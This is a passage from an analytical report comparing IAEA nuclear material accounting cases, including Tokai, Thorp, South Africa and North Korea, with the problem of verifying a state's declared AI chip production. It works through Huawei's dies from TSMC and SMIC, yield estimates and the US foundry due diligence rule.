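The IAEA responded by adopting a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurement techniques could detect at a given plant. Lyman notes that the agency's revised criteria of 1991 no longer included this target. Removing it did not change σMUF. Some people saw the removal as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suspects that it concealed how weak the accounting was.

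Fifteen years after Miller, Lyman asked whether anything had improved. He argued that measurement had not, citing mainly the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant, which was still 1% in 2001 and remains 1% in the 2022 glossary. But the unchanged figure can't show whether instruments have improved, because the IAEA hasn't revised these values since it set them in the 1970s, which the glossary says it did from operating experience at the time. The IAEA does update a separate list of target values for individual measurements as techniques improve. The uncertainty at a modern plant may well be below 1%, but reducing it by a factor of two or three would still leave the detectable loss far above 8 kilograms.

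Lyman also cited Rokkasho itself, which was then in start-up tests. Its inspection system had been in development since the early 1990s, and he considered it the state of the art, but he had seen no report claiming that it could meet the detection goals. The system's designers credited its success mostly to full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Inspectors also had to share a laboratory with the operator they were checking. They could not count on the same help from a state that was trying to hide something.

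### Plutonium in the gloveboxes at Tokai

Japan had already been through a long dispute over missing plutonium at a smaller plant. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, which makes reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, started up in 1988. Lyman writes that its operator, PNC, soon noticed unusual amounts of powder sticking to equipment inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Material that remains in equipment after an operator clears it out for an inventory is called residual holdup. The powder left in this way was still in the plant, but the physical inventory didn't include it, so it counted towards MUF.

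PNC and experts from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built an instrument to measure the holdup through the walls of the gloveboxes. Its uncertainty was about 15%, partly because of a measurement bias that more readings would not have removed. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms, more than eight significant quantities. Fifteen per cent of 69 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the instrument couldn't rule out that 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, had gone somewhere else.

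The IAEA therefore asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take the powder out and analyze it chemically. PNC resisted. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the dispute public. PNC then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the powder and install new equipment. It spent $100 million, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kilograms.

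The innocent explanation seems to have been right, at least for most of the 69 kilograms. But the last figure for unaccounted material was "less than 10" kilograms, which could still exceed a significant quantity, 8 kilograms. Reaching that figure took eight years from start-up, even though the detection goal was one month, the country was friendly, and the plant was full of inspectors' instruments. Inspectors can learn from this kind of alarm how much material they can't find, but at Tokai they could learn where it was only by taking the equipment apart.

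A second problem at Tokai was measuring the plutonium in leftover fuel scrap, which press reports in the mid-1990s put at 100 to 150 kilograms. Much of the scrap was so impure that the best available instrument measured its plutonium with an error of 10 to 50%, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4% for stored scrap. Even with a 10% error, the smallest detectable loss from 150 kilograms would be about 49 kilograms, or six significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that inspectors could sample it properly. Lyman could find no public record of how the programme ended.

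Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977, had a different discrepancy. It measured less plutonium in the spent fuel it received than had been estimated. By January 2003 the accumulated difference was 206 kilograms, nearly 3% of the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later Japan revised this to 59 kilograms. It attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay into americium and 12 to the metal tubes left over from the fuel.

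All three explanations are plausible, since reprocessing plants do lose plutonium in these ways. Lyman didn't allege a theft, but he doubted that anybody could know the amounts so exactly, given how poorly instruments measure plutonium in waste. The glossary also lists entries for waste and decay as "MUF tuners", adjustments that a state can use to set MUF to any value it likes if inspectors don't verify them. Even an honest late correction to the waste account can therefore be of little use as evidence.

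### Shorter periods, faster books, seals and cameras

Closing the balance more often would make smaller losses detectable, because less plutonium passes through the plant between inventories. At Rokkasho's scale, a week's throughput is about 144 kilograms of plutonium, and with a 1% error the detectable loss is just under 5 kilograms. Miller showed that weekly inventories would be enough to detect the sudden removal of 8 kilograms. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including preparation and cleaning out the equipment, so weekly inventories would leave no time to run the plant.

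Weekly balances also do little to detect slow theft. Stealing 8 kilograms over a year means taking about 150 grams a week, far below a weekly alarm level of more than 2 kilograms. If each of the 52 weekly tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the plant should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech proved a more general version of this. As Sandia National Laboratories summarizes their work, the best test for a slow loss of unknown pattern over a fixed period is a single balance for the whole period. If the overall false-alarm rate stays the same, dividing the year into months, or the plant into smaller areas, does not improve the chance of detection and can reduce it. This is because January's closing stock is February's opening stock, so when inspectors add up the monthly MUFs, every stock figure in between cancels out, leaving the annual balance. Avenhaus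 and Jaech considered only random errors, but Burr and Hamada later reached the same conclusion with systematic errors included. Shorter periods and smaller areas do help inspectors detect sudden losses and work out when and where a loss happened.

Near-real-time accountancy is meant to provide the benefit of frequent balances without stopping the plant. The operator keeps a running record of every item and transfer, with the uncertainty of each, and makes it available to the IAEA almost immediately. The operator uses a documented method to estimate any material in the pipes and tanks that can't be measured. The approach depends on the quality of those measurements and estimates.

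A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England accidentally tested near-real-time accounting. In 2001, officials from the plant's operator, BNFL, and from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had described the system there as fully operational. A feed pipe later began to leak dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell, and nobody noticed for eight months. By the time the operator confirmed the leak in 2005, about 83 cubic metres had escaped, containing some 190 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 20 significant quantities. Lyman found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who had their own access to the plant's data, noticed any sooner.

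The case counts against the claims made in 2001, but it doesn't clearly refute the method. The pipe fed one of the tanks in which the plant first measured incoming plutonium, so the lost material had never entered the plant's measured stock. The loss appeared as a difference between what had been shipped and what had arrived. The staff who kept the nuclear accounts were also the first to notice it, before any alert from the safety instruments, several of which were faulty. A material balance would probably have revealed the leak eventually, but much too late to meet a one-month goal.

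Seals and cameras avoid the measurement problem where they work. An inspector who finds an intact seal on a tank of plutonium solution has good reason to think, without measuring the contents again, that nobody has removed any. Plants also point cameras at the spent fuel pools and at the route by which fuel enters the process. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that much of a reprocessing plant is a tangle of pipes, valves and pumps that neither seals nor cameras can cover. They regard these devices as a useful supplement to accounting, not a replacement.

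The IAEA also replies that its inspectors look at the whole state. Stolen plutonium usually needs further processing before it can go into a weapon, so they might find the secret workshop even if they missed the theft. The agency has therefore relaxed accounting at some declared plants in states where it has found no sign of hidden activities. Kuperman and colleagues reasonably object that relaxing the accounting requires great confidence in the search for hidden sites, and that a state could send the material abroad for processing.

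These thresholds all apply to loose material. The IAEA doesn't use the statistical test for sealed fuel assemblies and other countable items. Their MUF should be zero, and inspectors have to investigate even one missing item. Inspectors could treat chips the same way if they had a serial number for each one. If they had only totals estimated from wafers or revenue, they would need an alarm level, and they could miss hidden chips if the discrepancy was below it.

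## Checking the first nuclear declarations of South Africa and North Korea

Inspectors at a plant like Tokai can start from last year's inventory, but a state's first declaration may cover years of production that no inspector saw. Inspectors then have to work out from the remaining records and traces how much the state could have made. The IAEA had to do this in South Africa from 1991 and in North Korea from 1992. It reached a conclusion in South Africa within two years but never reached one in North Korea.

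### South Africa's operating records

South Africa made highly enriched uranium for nuclear bombs at a pilot plant near Pretoria. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the end of the programme, says the country completed six of seven planned bombs and took them apart in 1990 and 1991. The government then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), accepted IAEA inspection and, on 30 October 1991, sent the agency an inventory of its nuclear material that didn't mention the bombs.

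By then workers had melted the bomb uranium into ingots. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall that the ingots weighed some hundreds of kilograms in total. Inspectors could weigh and analyze them, so it was easier to check whether the declaration was correct. But the IAEA's member states had also asked whether it was complete. To check that, inspectors needed to know how much the plant had ever produced.

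An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.7% is uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs. It produces a small amount of uranium with much more uranium-235 and a large remainder with less, called tails. The process doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so once the plant is empty:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails − uranium-235 lost

If the right-hand side comes to more than the declared product, the state may have kept some uranium back.

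The inspectors also needed the plant's operating history, because the plant had not run steadily. According to Stumpf, it produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 a runaway chemical reaction in the gas stopped the plant, and it produced no more until July 1981. For seven months in 1986 it made low-enriched fuel for a power station instead, and it closed in February 1990. An outsider who assumed constant output over those twelve years would have counted about two and a half years when the plant made no bomb uranium.

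The plant's operators had kept 15 years of records, apparently against their own rules. One inspector says in the PNNL conversations that the team used hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's operation from these records, and could do so only because the records were so detailed.

The tails were the worst problem. South Africa had more than 270 cylinders of them, and Stumpf writes that together they contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. Because tails have little value, the operators had not mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly or analyzed them accurately enough for inspectors.

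A hypothetical plant shows how this could produce an apparent discrepancy. The plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, and declared 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90%, which contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235. If nothing was lost, the other 441 kilograms should be in 99.7 tonnes of tails, at an average concentration of 0.442%. If inspectors measure 0.417%, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 seem to be missing, which is one significant quantity. The state may have hidden it, or the samples may have come from unrepresentative parts of badly mixed cylinders. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.025 percentage points, the smallest detectable loss is about 82 kilograms.

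Inspectors also had to estimate the uranium in the plant's waste, which was stored in thousands of drums on a hill where cobras and pythons lived. The team found it hard to draw a properly random sample when that meant reaching the last drum in the last row.

South Africa's own records were the main evidence for its declaration, so the IAEA had to consider whether they were forged. The government wouldn't let the records leave the country but allowed inspectors to take samples of the paper and ink. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated the samples, and their results agreed with each other and with the dates on the records. The inspector who had worked through the records never doubted them, because the people who wrote them had quirks that he thought nobody could fake.

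The dating was good evidence that the records weren't fabricated for the inspectors in 1991. It couldn't rule out false entries made when the records were first kept, but Stumpf says the government wasn't seriously considering the NPT in the 1970s, so the plant's staff had little reason to prepare for inspectors.

In March 1993, President de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. Demetrius Perricos, an inspector who later co-wrote *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), says in the PNNL conversations that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself. South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than it could have needed for its one research reactor.

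Perricos then led the team that checked the dismantled weapons, a task closer to counting chips. South Africa had kept important parts from each bomb and a numbered record of what went into it, so the team could match parts to records one by one. This took about four days in a vault, while the IAEA spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared production. Stumpf reports a positive verdict in September 1993, although Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work on the completeness of low-enriched uranium production was still going on.

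Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, considers the material accounting complicated but well within the agency's abilities. That is probably right about the skills required, but the inspectors also had unusual help. South Africa invited them to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", gave them its documents and made its staff available for questions. Perricos considers access the most important factor, and says the openness made it easier to accept some of the team's findings. If the real uncertainty was anything like the invented plant's, the material balance alone could not have ruled out a hidden bomb's worth of uranium, and the IAEA must have relied heavily on this openness.

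### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that officials declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. They said that it came from a few damaged fuel rods in a small reactor at Yongbyon, and that a plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory had separated it in a single campaign in 1990.

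Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and residues in the plant, including smears from the gloveboxes at the end of the separation process. Laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States analyzed them. The results contradicted the declared history in several ways.

The first contradiction was about dates. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, after which it starts to build up again. If the separation removed all of it, and the americium's own slow decay is ignored, then after *t* years:

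americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, smears taken in 1992 should all have had a ratio near 10%. The IAEA's results instead suggested separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore show the same share, but the samples didn't. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). North Korea had to have more plutonium that matched the waste, as well as more waste that matched the plutonium. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or run at higher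 power, than North Korea claimed, which again implied more plutonium.

North Korea replied that the waste had become mixed with older waste from a small experiment in 1975, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied between fuel rods. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glovebox measurements. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account, whereas South Africa had provided 15 years of them.

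The samples showed that the declaration was probably incomplete, but not by how much. The plutonium isotopes in a smear will be the same whether the campaign produced 10 grams or 10 kilograms. IAEA inspectors considered whether North Korea had processed extra fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of additional plutonium, or had removed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which would have yielded several kilograms. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms. Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* later gave 10 kilograms as a reasonable upper limit. Both were estimates rather than measurements, and both allowed for more than the significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

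### The request for a special inspection

The missing waste offered a way to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, separating the declared 100 grams would have produced about 20 cubic metres of waste, and separating 8 kilograms would have produced about 1,600.

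Other governments had meanwhile given the IAEA satellite photographs of two suspicious sites at Yongbyon. One had resembled the waste stores that the Soviet Union supplied with its research reactors, but it was later covered with earth and planted with trees. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992 and seen one storey with military equipment inside. Older photographs showed a lower storey, since buried, and trenches that might have held pipes from the laboratory.

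The IAEA first asked to visit the sites informally, under a standing invitation North Korea had issued in May. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the safeguards agreement allowed a "special inspection" if the information from a state was not adequate for the agency to do its job. Blix formally requested one on 9 February 1993. The IAEA had never before used this power at an undeclared site.

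The photographs also set a precedent. A former IAEA official says in the PNNL conversations that the agency's governing board had previously opposed using information that not every state could supply. After seeing the satellite images, the board endorsed the request on 25 February and called on North Korea to give access. On 12 March, North Korea announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

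Inspectors had another chance to reconstruct North Korea's nuclear history in 1994, when the country unloaded the Yongbyon reactor. North Korea claimed that the reactor still contained almost all its original fuel. Inspectors wanted to set aside rods from known positions and measure them later, which would have shown whether the claim was true. North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting them select the rods. It offered to let them sample rods from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell where in the reactor a rod had been. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) describes the loss as irreversible. In 2002 the agency still could not confirm the 1992 declaration, according to its *Report by the Director General*.

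Checks on declared material can also miss a secret programme, because the accounts can balance perfectly without it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts how Iraq was found, after the 1991 Gulf War, to have run a large secret weapons programme alongside its inspected research, partly at nearby sites. This failure and the experience in North Korea and South Africa led to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can sign with the IAEA. Baker says that states that sign must also declare some non-nuclear sites, and that the protocol makes it much easier politically for the IAEA to inspect a suspicious place. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, dates a series of major changes to the inspection system to mid-1997.

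### What a chip or a factory could reveal

A laboratory can date plutonium without trusting its owner, but there is no equally good test for chips, because most of the evidence that might reveal past output consists of numbers and files that the manufacturer created. The suggestions below are inferences from the nuclear cases and general manufacturing practice, and they would need testing before a treaty relied on them.

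Serial numbers are the simplest possibility. If a company numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and inspectors pick *k* chips at random from everything it made and find that the highest number is *m*, a standard estimate of total output is:

total ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Allied statisticians used this kind of calculation in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. If inspectors look at 99 chips and the highest serial number is 49,500, the company has probably made about 50,000. If the state has declared only 42,000, it has to explain the other 8,000 or so.

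But a state could hide the last 8,000 chips off the production line. Inspectors sampling the declared stock would then find a highest serial number near 42,000, and the calculation would support the false declaration. They would get a better estimate by sampling chips the state doesn't control, such as exported or secondhand ones. A company may also skip numbers or start a new series for each product. For Nvidia chips, the estimate would give world production, not one country's share, so the method would be most useful for chips that a state makes and keeps at home, which foreign sales records don't cover.

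Markings on the die might reveal more. A visible revision number shows which version of the design a factory used, and so the earliest date it could have made the chip, but not how many it made. Some chips also store an electronic identifier that records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, test records show that 45 worked, and the state's register contains 30 of them. Then 15 working chips are missing from the register. As with Blix's gloves, the declared chips would be evidence that others exist. A state could avoid this by hiding every chip from a wafer, though that might leave a gap in the lot numbers. Without the test records, inspectors couldn't tell hidden dies from failed ones. They would also probably need the manufacturer's help to read the identifiers.

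The closest equivalent to South Africa's operating records is a factory's tool logs, which record the wafers that pass through each machine. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so a forger would have to alter many logs consistently. However, inspectors can't date an electronic file by its paper or ink, and anyone who controls the system can change its timestamps. Inspectors would want copies from outside the factory, such as service data held by the machines' makers. They would also need to know which design each wafer carried.

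Even authentic logs would leave an error like the one in South Africa's enrichment tails. If a factory processed 20,000 wafers with 60 AI dies on each, it made 1.2 million dies. An error of two percentage points in the yield would change the count of working chips by 24,000.

Chipmaking probably has no counterpart to North Korea's nuclear waste. Making phone chips also produces used chemicals and broken silicon, so an inspector couldn't work out from their volume how many AI chips a factory had made.

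States would also be better prepared than North Korea was. In the PNNL conversations, one former official recalls that North Korea accepted the smears voluntarily, two years before they became obligatory, and another says it didn't know how powerful the technique was. A government negotiating a chip treaty would know which traces inspectors planned to use, and could have its factories renumber chips or delete logs before signing. The best evidence would therefore be whatever people created before they expected an inspection, particularly chips and records already abroad.

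An agreement could at least require factories and vendors to preserve their logs, test results and sales records from the day negotiations become public. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to register their chips, while the IAEA needed 21 months to check one pilot enrichment plant with the owner's full cooperation. Inspectors would still be checking the first register long after the deadline, and without a preservation requirement, a factory that routinely overwrites its logs could legally destroy the evidence in the meantime.

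## Foundry output: Huawei's chips from TSMC and SMIC

Factory logs record wafers, so inspectors who obtained them would still have to convert wafer counts into chip counts. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is a good test of that conversion. TSMC in Taiwan made millions of dies for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders placed in another company's name, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, now makes them as well.

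### From wafers to chips

To estimate output, an inspector multiplies along the production chain:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

The packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, supplies figures for the Ascend 910C, a package that combines two "910B" dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each die covers 665.61 square millimetres. A wafer 300 millimetres across has the area of about 106 such dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and dies of area *A* is:

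dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

This gives 80, which is also CSIS's estimate. CSIS's sources put the yield at about 20% and the packaging yield at about 75%, and said that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If every one of those wafers carried Ascend dies, a month's output would be:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 50,000 × 80 | 4,000,000 |
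| Working dies | × 20% | 800,000 |
| Assembled packages | ÷ 2 | 400,000 |
| Working chips | × 75% | 300,000 |

CSIS thinks SMIC is unlikely to use all its capacity for Huawei's AI chips, because Huawei also needs phone and network chips and SMIC has other customers.

The total depends heavily on the yield. At 30% the same wafers would give 450,000 chips a month, and at 10% only 150,000. A ten-point change from 20% adds or removes half the output, or 1.8 million chips over a year. The same change would matter much less at a factory with few defects, where going from 70% to 80% adds only a seventh. An error in the yield estimate is also systematic, so counting more wafers won't correct it.

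The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40%, but CSIS's sources insisted that it was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance. According to CSIS, Huawei has little demand for these dies, but they can still compute. A treaty would have to say whether reported yield includes them. Otherwise, a factory could honestly report 20% while making far more usable dies than that.

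An outsider can estimate yield from die size. Defects land at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, if a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip has a 70% yield, the same defect density implies a 12% yield for an 800 mm² die. The same calculation gives 18% for the 910B die, close to CSIS's figure. But CSIS puts SMIC's yield on phone chips between 50% and 70%, and starting from 50% gives about 3% for the 910B.

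The number of working dies also depends heavily on which design is on the wafers. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, probably because smaller dies yield better. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, a wafer would give about 50 working 950 dies but only 14 working 910B dies. An estimate based on an exact wafer count could therefore still be wrong by a factor of three and a half if it assumed the wrong design.

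### The rejected dies

A finished chip usually has a serial number and a buyer, but a rejected die has neither. At a 20% yield, a factory produces four rejected dies for every good one. These rejects resemble South Africa's uranium tails, which nobody had measured carefully. An inspector who has to rely on the factory's own yield figure is in effect accounting for bulk material, even though each die is a separate object.

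A state could exploit this by reporting working dies as defective. Before its expansion, SMIC was processing about 20,000 of these advanced wafers a month. Suppose they all carried 910B dies, and 20% of the dies worked but SMIC reported that only 15% did. The wafer count would be correct and the false yield would look plausible, but the factory could divert enough dies for 30,000 finished chips a month.

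A state could also hide chips by overstating how many packages fail. In the larger example above, 100,000 packages fail each month, each containing two dies that had passed their tests and eight stacks of memory.

Inspectors could require the factory to keep rejected dies and record each one's wafer and position. They could then count the rejects and test a random sample. If 5% of the dies in the scrap store worked, 45 tests would give a 90% chance of finding at least one working die, by the formula Baker uses for missing chips. However, a state would more likely remove working dies than leave them there, so the count would matter as much as the tests.

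Inspectors would do better to choose finished wafers at random and test every die before the factory sorts them. A hundred wafers carry about 8,000 dies, so if the dies failed independently, the sampling error in the yield would be less than half a percentage point. Defects tend to cluster, which would make the real error larger, but inspectors should still be able to tell a falsely declared yield of 15% from a true yield of 20%. They could not use this method on wafers that SMIC processed before they arrived.

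### Dies for a customer named Sophgo

TSMC's records would come from outside the state under inspection, which makes them more trustworthy than SMIC's, but they could still mislead an inspector about who received the chips. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made Ascend dies for Sophgo, which the US House Select Committee on China calls Huawei's front company. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

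TSMC's role came to light through teardowns of Huawei's products. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that TSMC had made Huawei's latest AI processors. A year later, Adamson, Khan and colleagues wrote in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a report for the Institute for Progress, that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Inspectors may not always have this evidence, since Beijing has targeted a consultancy that publishes such teardowns, according to the South China Morning Post.

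A teardown can't show how many more of the dies exist. US government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip industry consultancy SemiAnalysis, puts the number above 2.9 million. The two figures differ by about 900,000 dies, enough for 450,000 packages of the 910C, even though all the dies came from one foundry that presumably invoiced its customer for every wafer.

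TSMC could have counted the dies accurately but recorded a false customer name. The false name might not affect a balance for China as a whole, since the dies went there under either name. It would matter if the front company were registered in Singapore, for example, because inspectors would then look for the dies in the wrong state's declaration. A lie about the chip's purpose would also matter, since the dies might then be missing from every total for AI chips. Inspectors could reduce that risk by classifying dies by area and transistor count instead of relying on the customer's description.

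Huawei stored the dies unpackaged, in what Patel and colleagues call a "die bank", and drew on them through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the bank to last up to nine more months. If China had declared only finished chips during that time, its declaration could have been correct and complete while Huawei held the parts for hundreds of thousands more. A treaty would need to require states to declare unpackaged dies and loose memory as well.

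### What the US now asks of foundries

The US government responded with the foundry due diligence rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published it on 16 January 2025.

Foundries had found it hard to tell when a customer misdescribed a design, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The new foundry rule covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced processes. It presumes that such a chip is a restricted AI chip until one of three parties accepted by BIS attests otherwise: an approved or authorized designer, an approved packaging company, or the foundry itself if it packages the chip. A chip can also fall outside the restricted class if its transistor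 count is below a limit of around 30 to 40 billion, which depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

To count as authorized, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries and can't have a parent company in China. It must also give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes on to BIS, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains. The foundry must vet these customers and report quarterly on the restricted chips it makes for them. PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare* gives 31 January 2025 as the start of the first reporting period.

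The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Designers were due to face a stricter test after 13 April 2026. Those not yet on the approved list would then keep their authorized status for only 180 days after applying to join it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

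Its reach is less clear. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce a related regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS that this had created doubt about whether a foundry could now send unpackaged dies to a non-approved designer outside China without the checks. He asked BIS to confirm that it could not. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS had already said that the pause does not excuse exporters from older licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, wherever the recipient is. That guidance would not help if a foundry believed its customer was not Chinese.

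The quarterly reports are probably the most useful part of the rule for a chip balance. They link chips to a vetted designer, and the foundry writes them as part of its normal business. But they go to the US government, not to any international body, and they began after Sophgo's orders had been filled. The vetting can also fail. CSIS warns that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has continued to use shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. These aren't AI chips, but if the claim is right, inspectors still can't assume that the customers named in a foundry's books are the real buyers.

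### Books kept by the inspected state

Inspectors would have to worry about false quantities in SMIC's records as well as false customer names, because SMIC is a Chinese company under the authority of the government whose declaration they would be checking.

SMIC could make a false declaration by misreporting only its yield. Adamson and colleagues cite yield estimates for Ascend chips between 5% and 20%, and the Financial Times reported 40%. If SMIC reported any figure from 5% to 40%, no outside analyst could confidently call it false.

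Even accurate records from SMIC could leave out chips made at other factories. Patel and colleagues describe a network of plants that they believe Huawei owns and operates, and mention reports that these plants together could produce more than SMIC in 2026. They say that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. A balance for China would need to include the output of every such plant.

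### How far apart the independent estimates are

Without trusted books, the alternative is to rely on outside estimates. These are the main ones for Huawei, in whole chips:

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department official | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

The Washington Examiner reported the official's figure and noted that other estimates were closer to 1 million. Patel and colleagues considered 200,000 far too low. The figures may not measure exactly the same thing, because an estimate of what China could make by itself would leave out chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies.

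Adamson and colleagues compared five estimates after converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's B300. One 910C counts as about a fifth of a B300. For 2025, the estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000. The highest came from SemiAnalysis and was about 50% above Bloomberg's 95,000. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected a fall to 62,000, while Bloomberg expected a rise to 160,000.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate supports a rise, as does a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues agree closely on 2025, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. Adamson and colleagues point out that forecasts of Chinese production mostly rest on models of factory capacity. When they wrote, no teardown had found a Huawei AI chip with a die made in China, and they thought it possible that China had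 not yet made any in volume. Patel and colleagues, writing at about the same time, expected SMIC to make dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. These two views would leave an inspector uncertain by more than 2 million dies.

Other Chinese designers add to the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Huawei has produced about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. Its figures for nine smaller designers, including units of Alibaba and Baidu, total about 1.2 million chips. Huawei's chips therefore make up about half of the total by number but provide more than three quarters of the computing capacity. ChinaTalk estimates the combined capacity of all these firms' chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Much of the evidence comes from company reports, and several of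 the firms plan to go public, which should produce more. A prospectus may be more candid than a treaty declaration because executives write it for investors rather than arms inspectors.

### Memory, packaging and tools

Inspectors can also ask how many chips a state could possibly have made. An Ascend 910C needs two logic dies, eight stacks of memory and a place on a packaging line, so its output can't exceed the scarcest of the three:

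finished 910Cs ≤ packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packages the lines can assemble)

Chipmaking tools also limit the number of dies. In the table below, the rows based on wafers assume a 20% yield and a 75% packaging yield, as in the earlier example. The rows based on memory do not account for packaging losses.

| Limit | Size | 910Cs it would allow | Who has the records |
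|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines at SMIC | 85,000 wafers a month | 6.1 million a year | ASML, in the Netherlands |
| SMIC's advanced capacity, end of 2025 | 45,000 wafers a month | 3.2 million a year | SMIC |
| Foreign memory bought by China | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million in total | Mostly Samsung, in South Korea |
| Chinese-made memory in 2026 | about 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000 | CXMT, in China |

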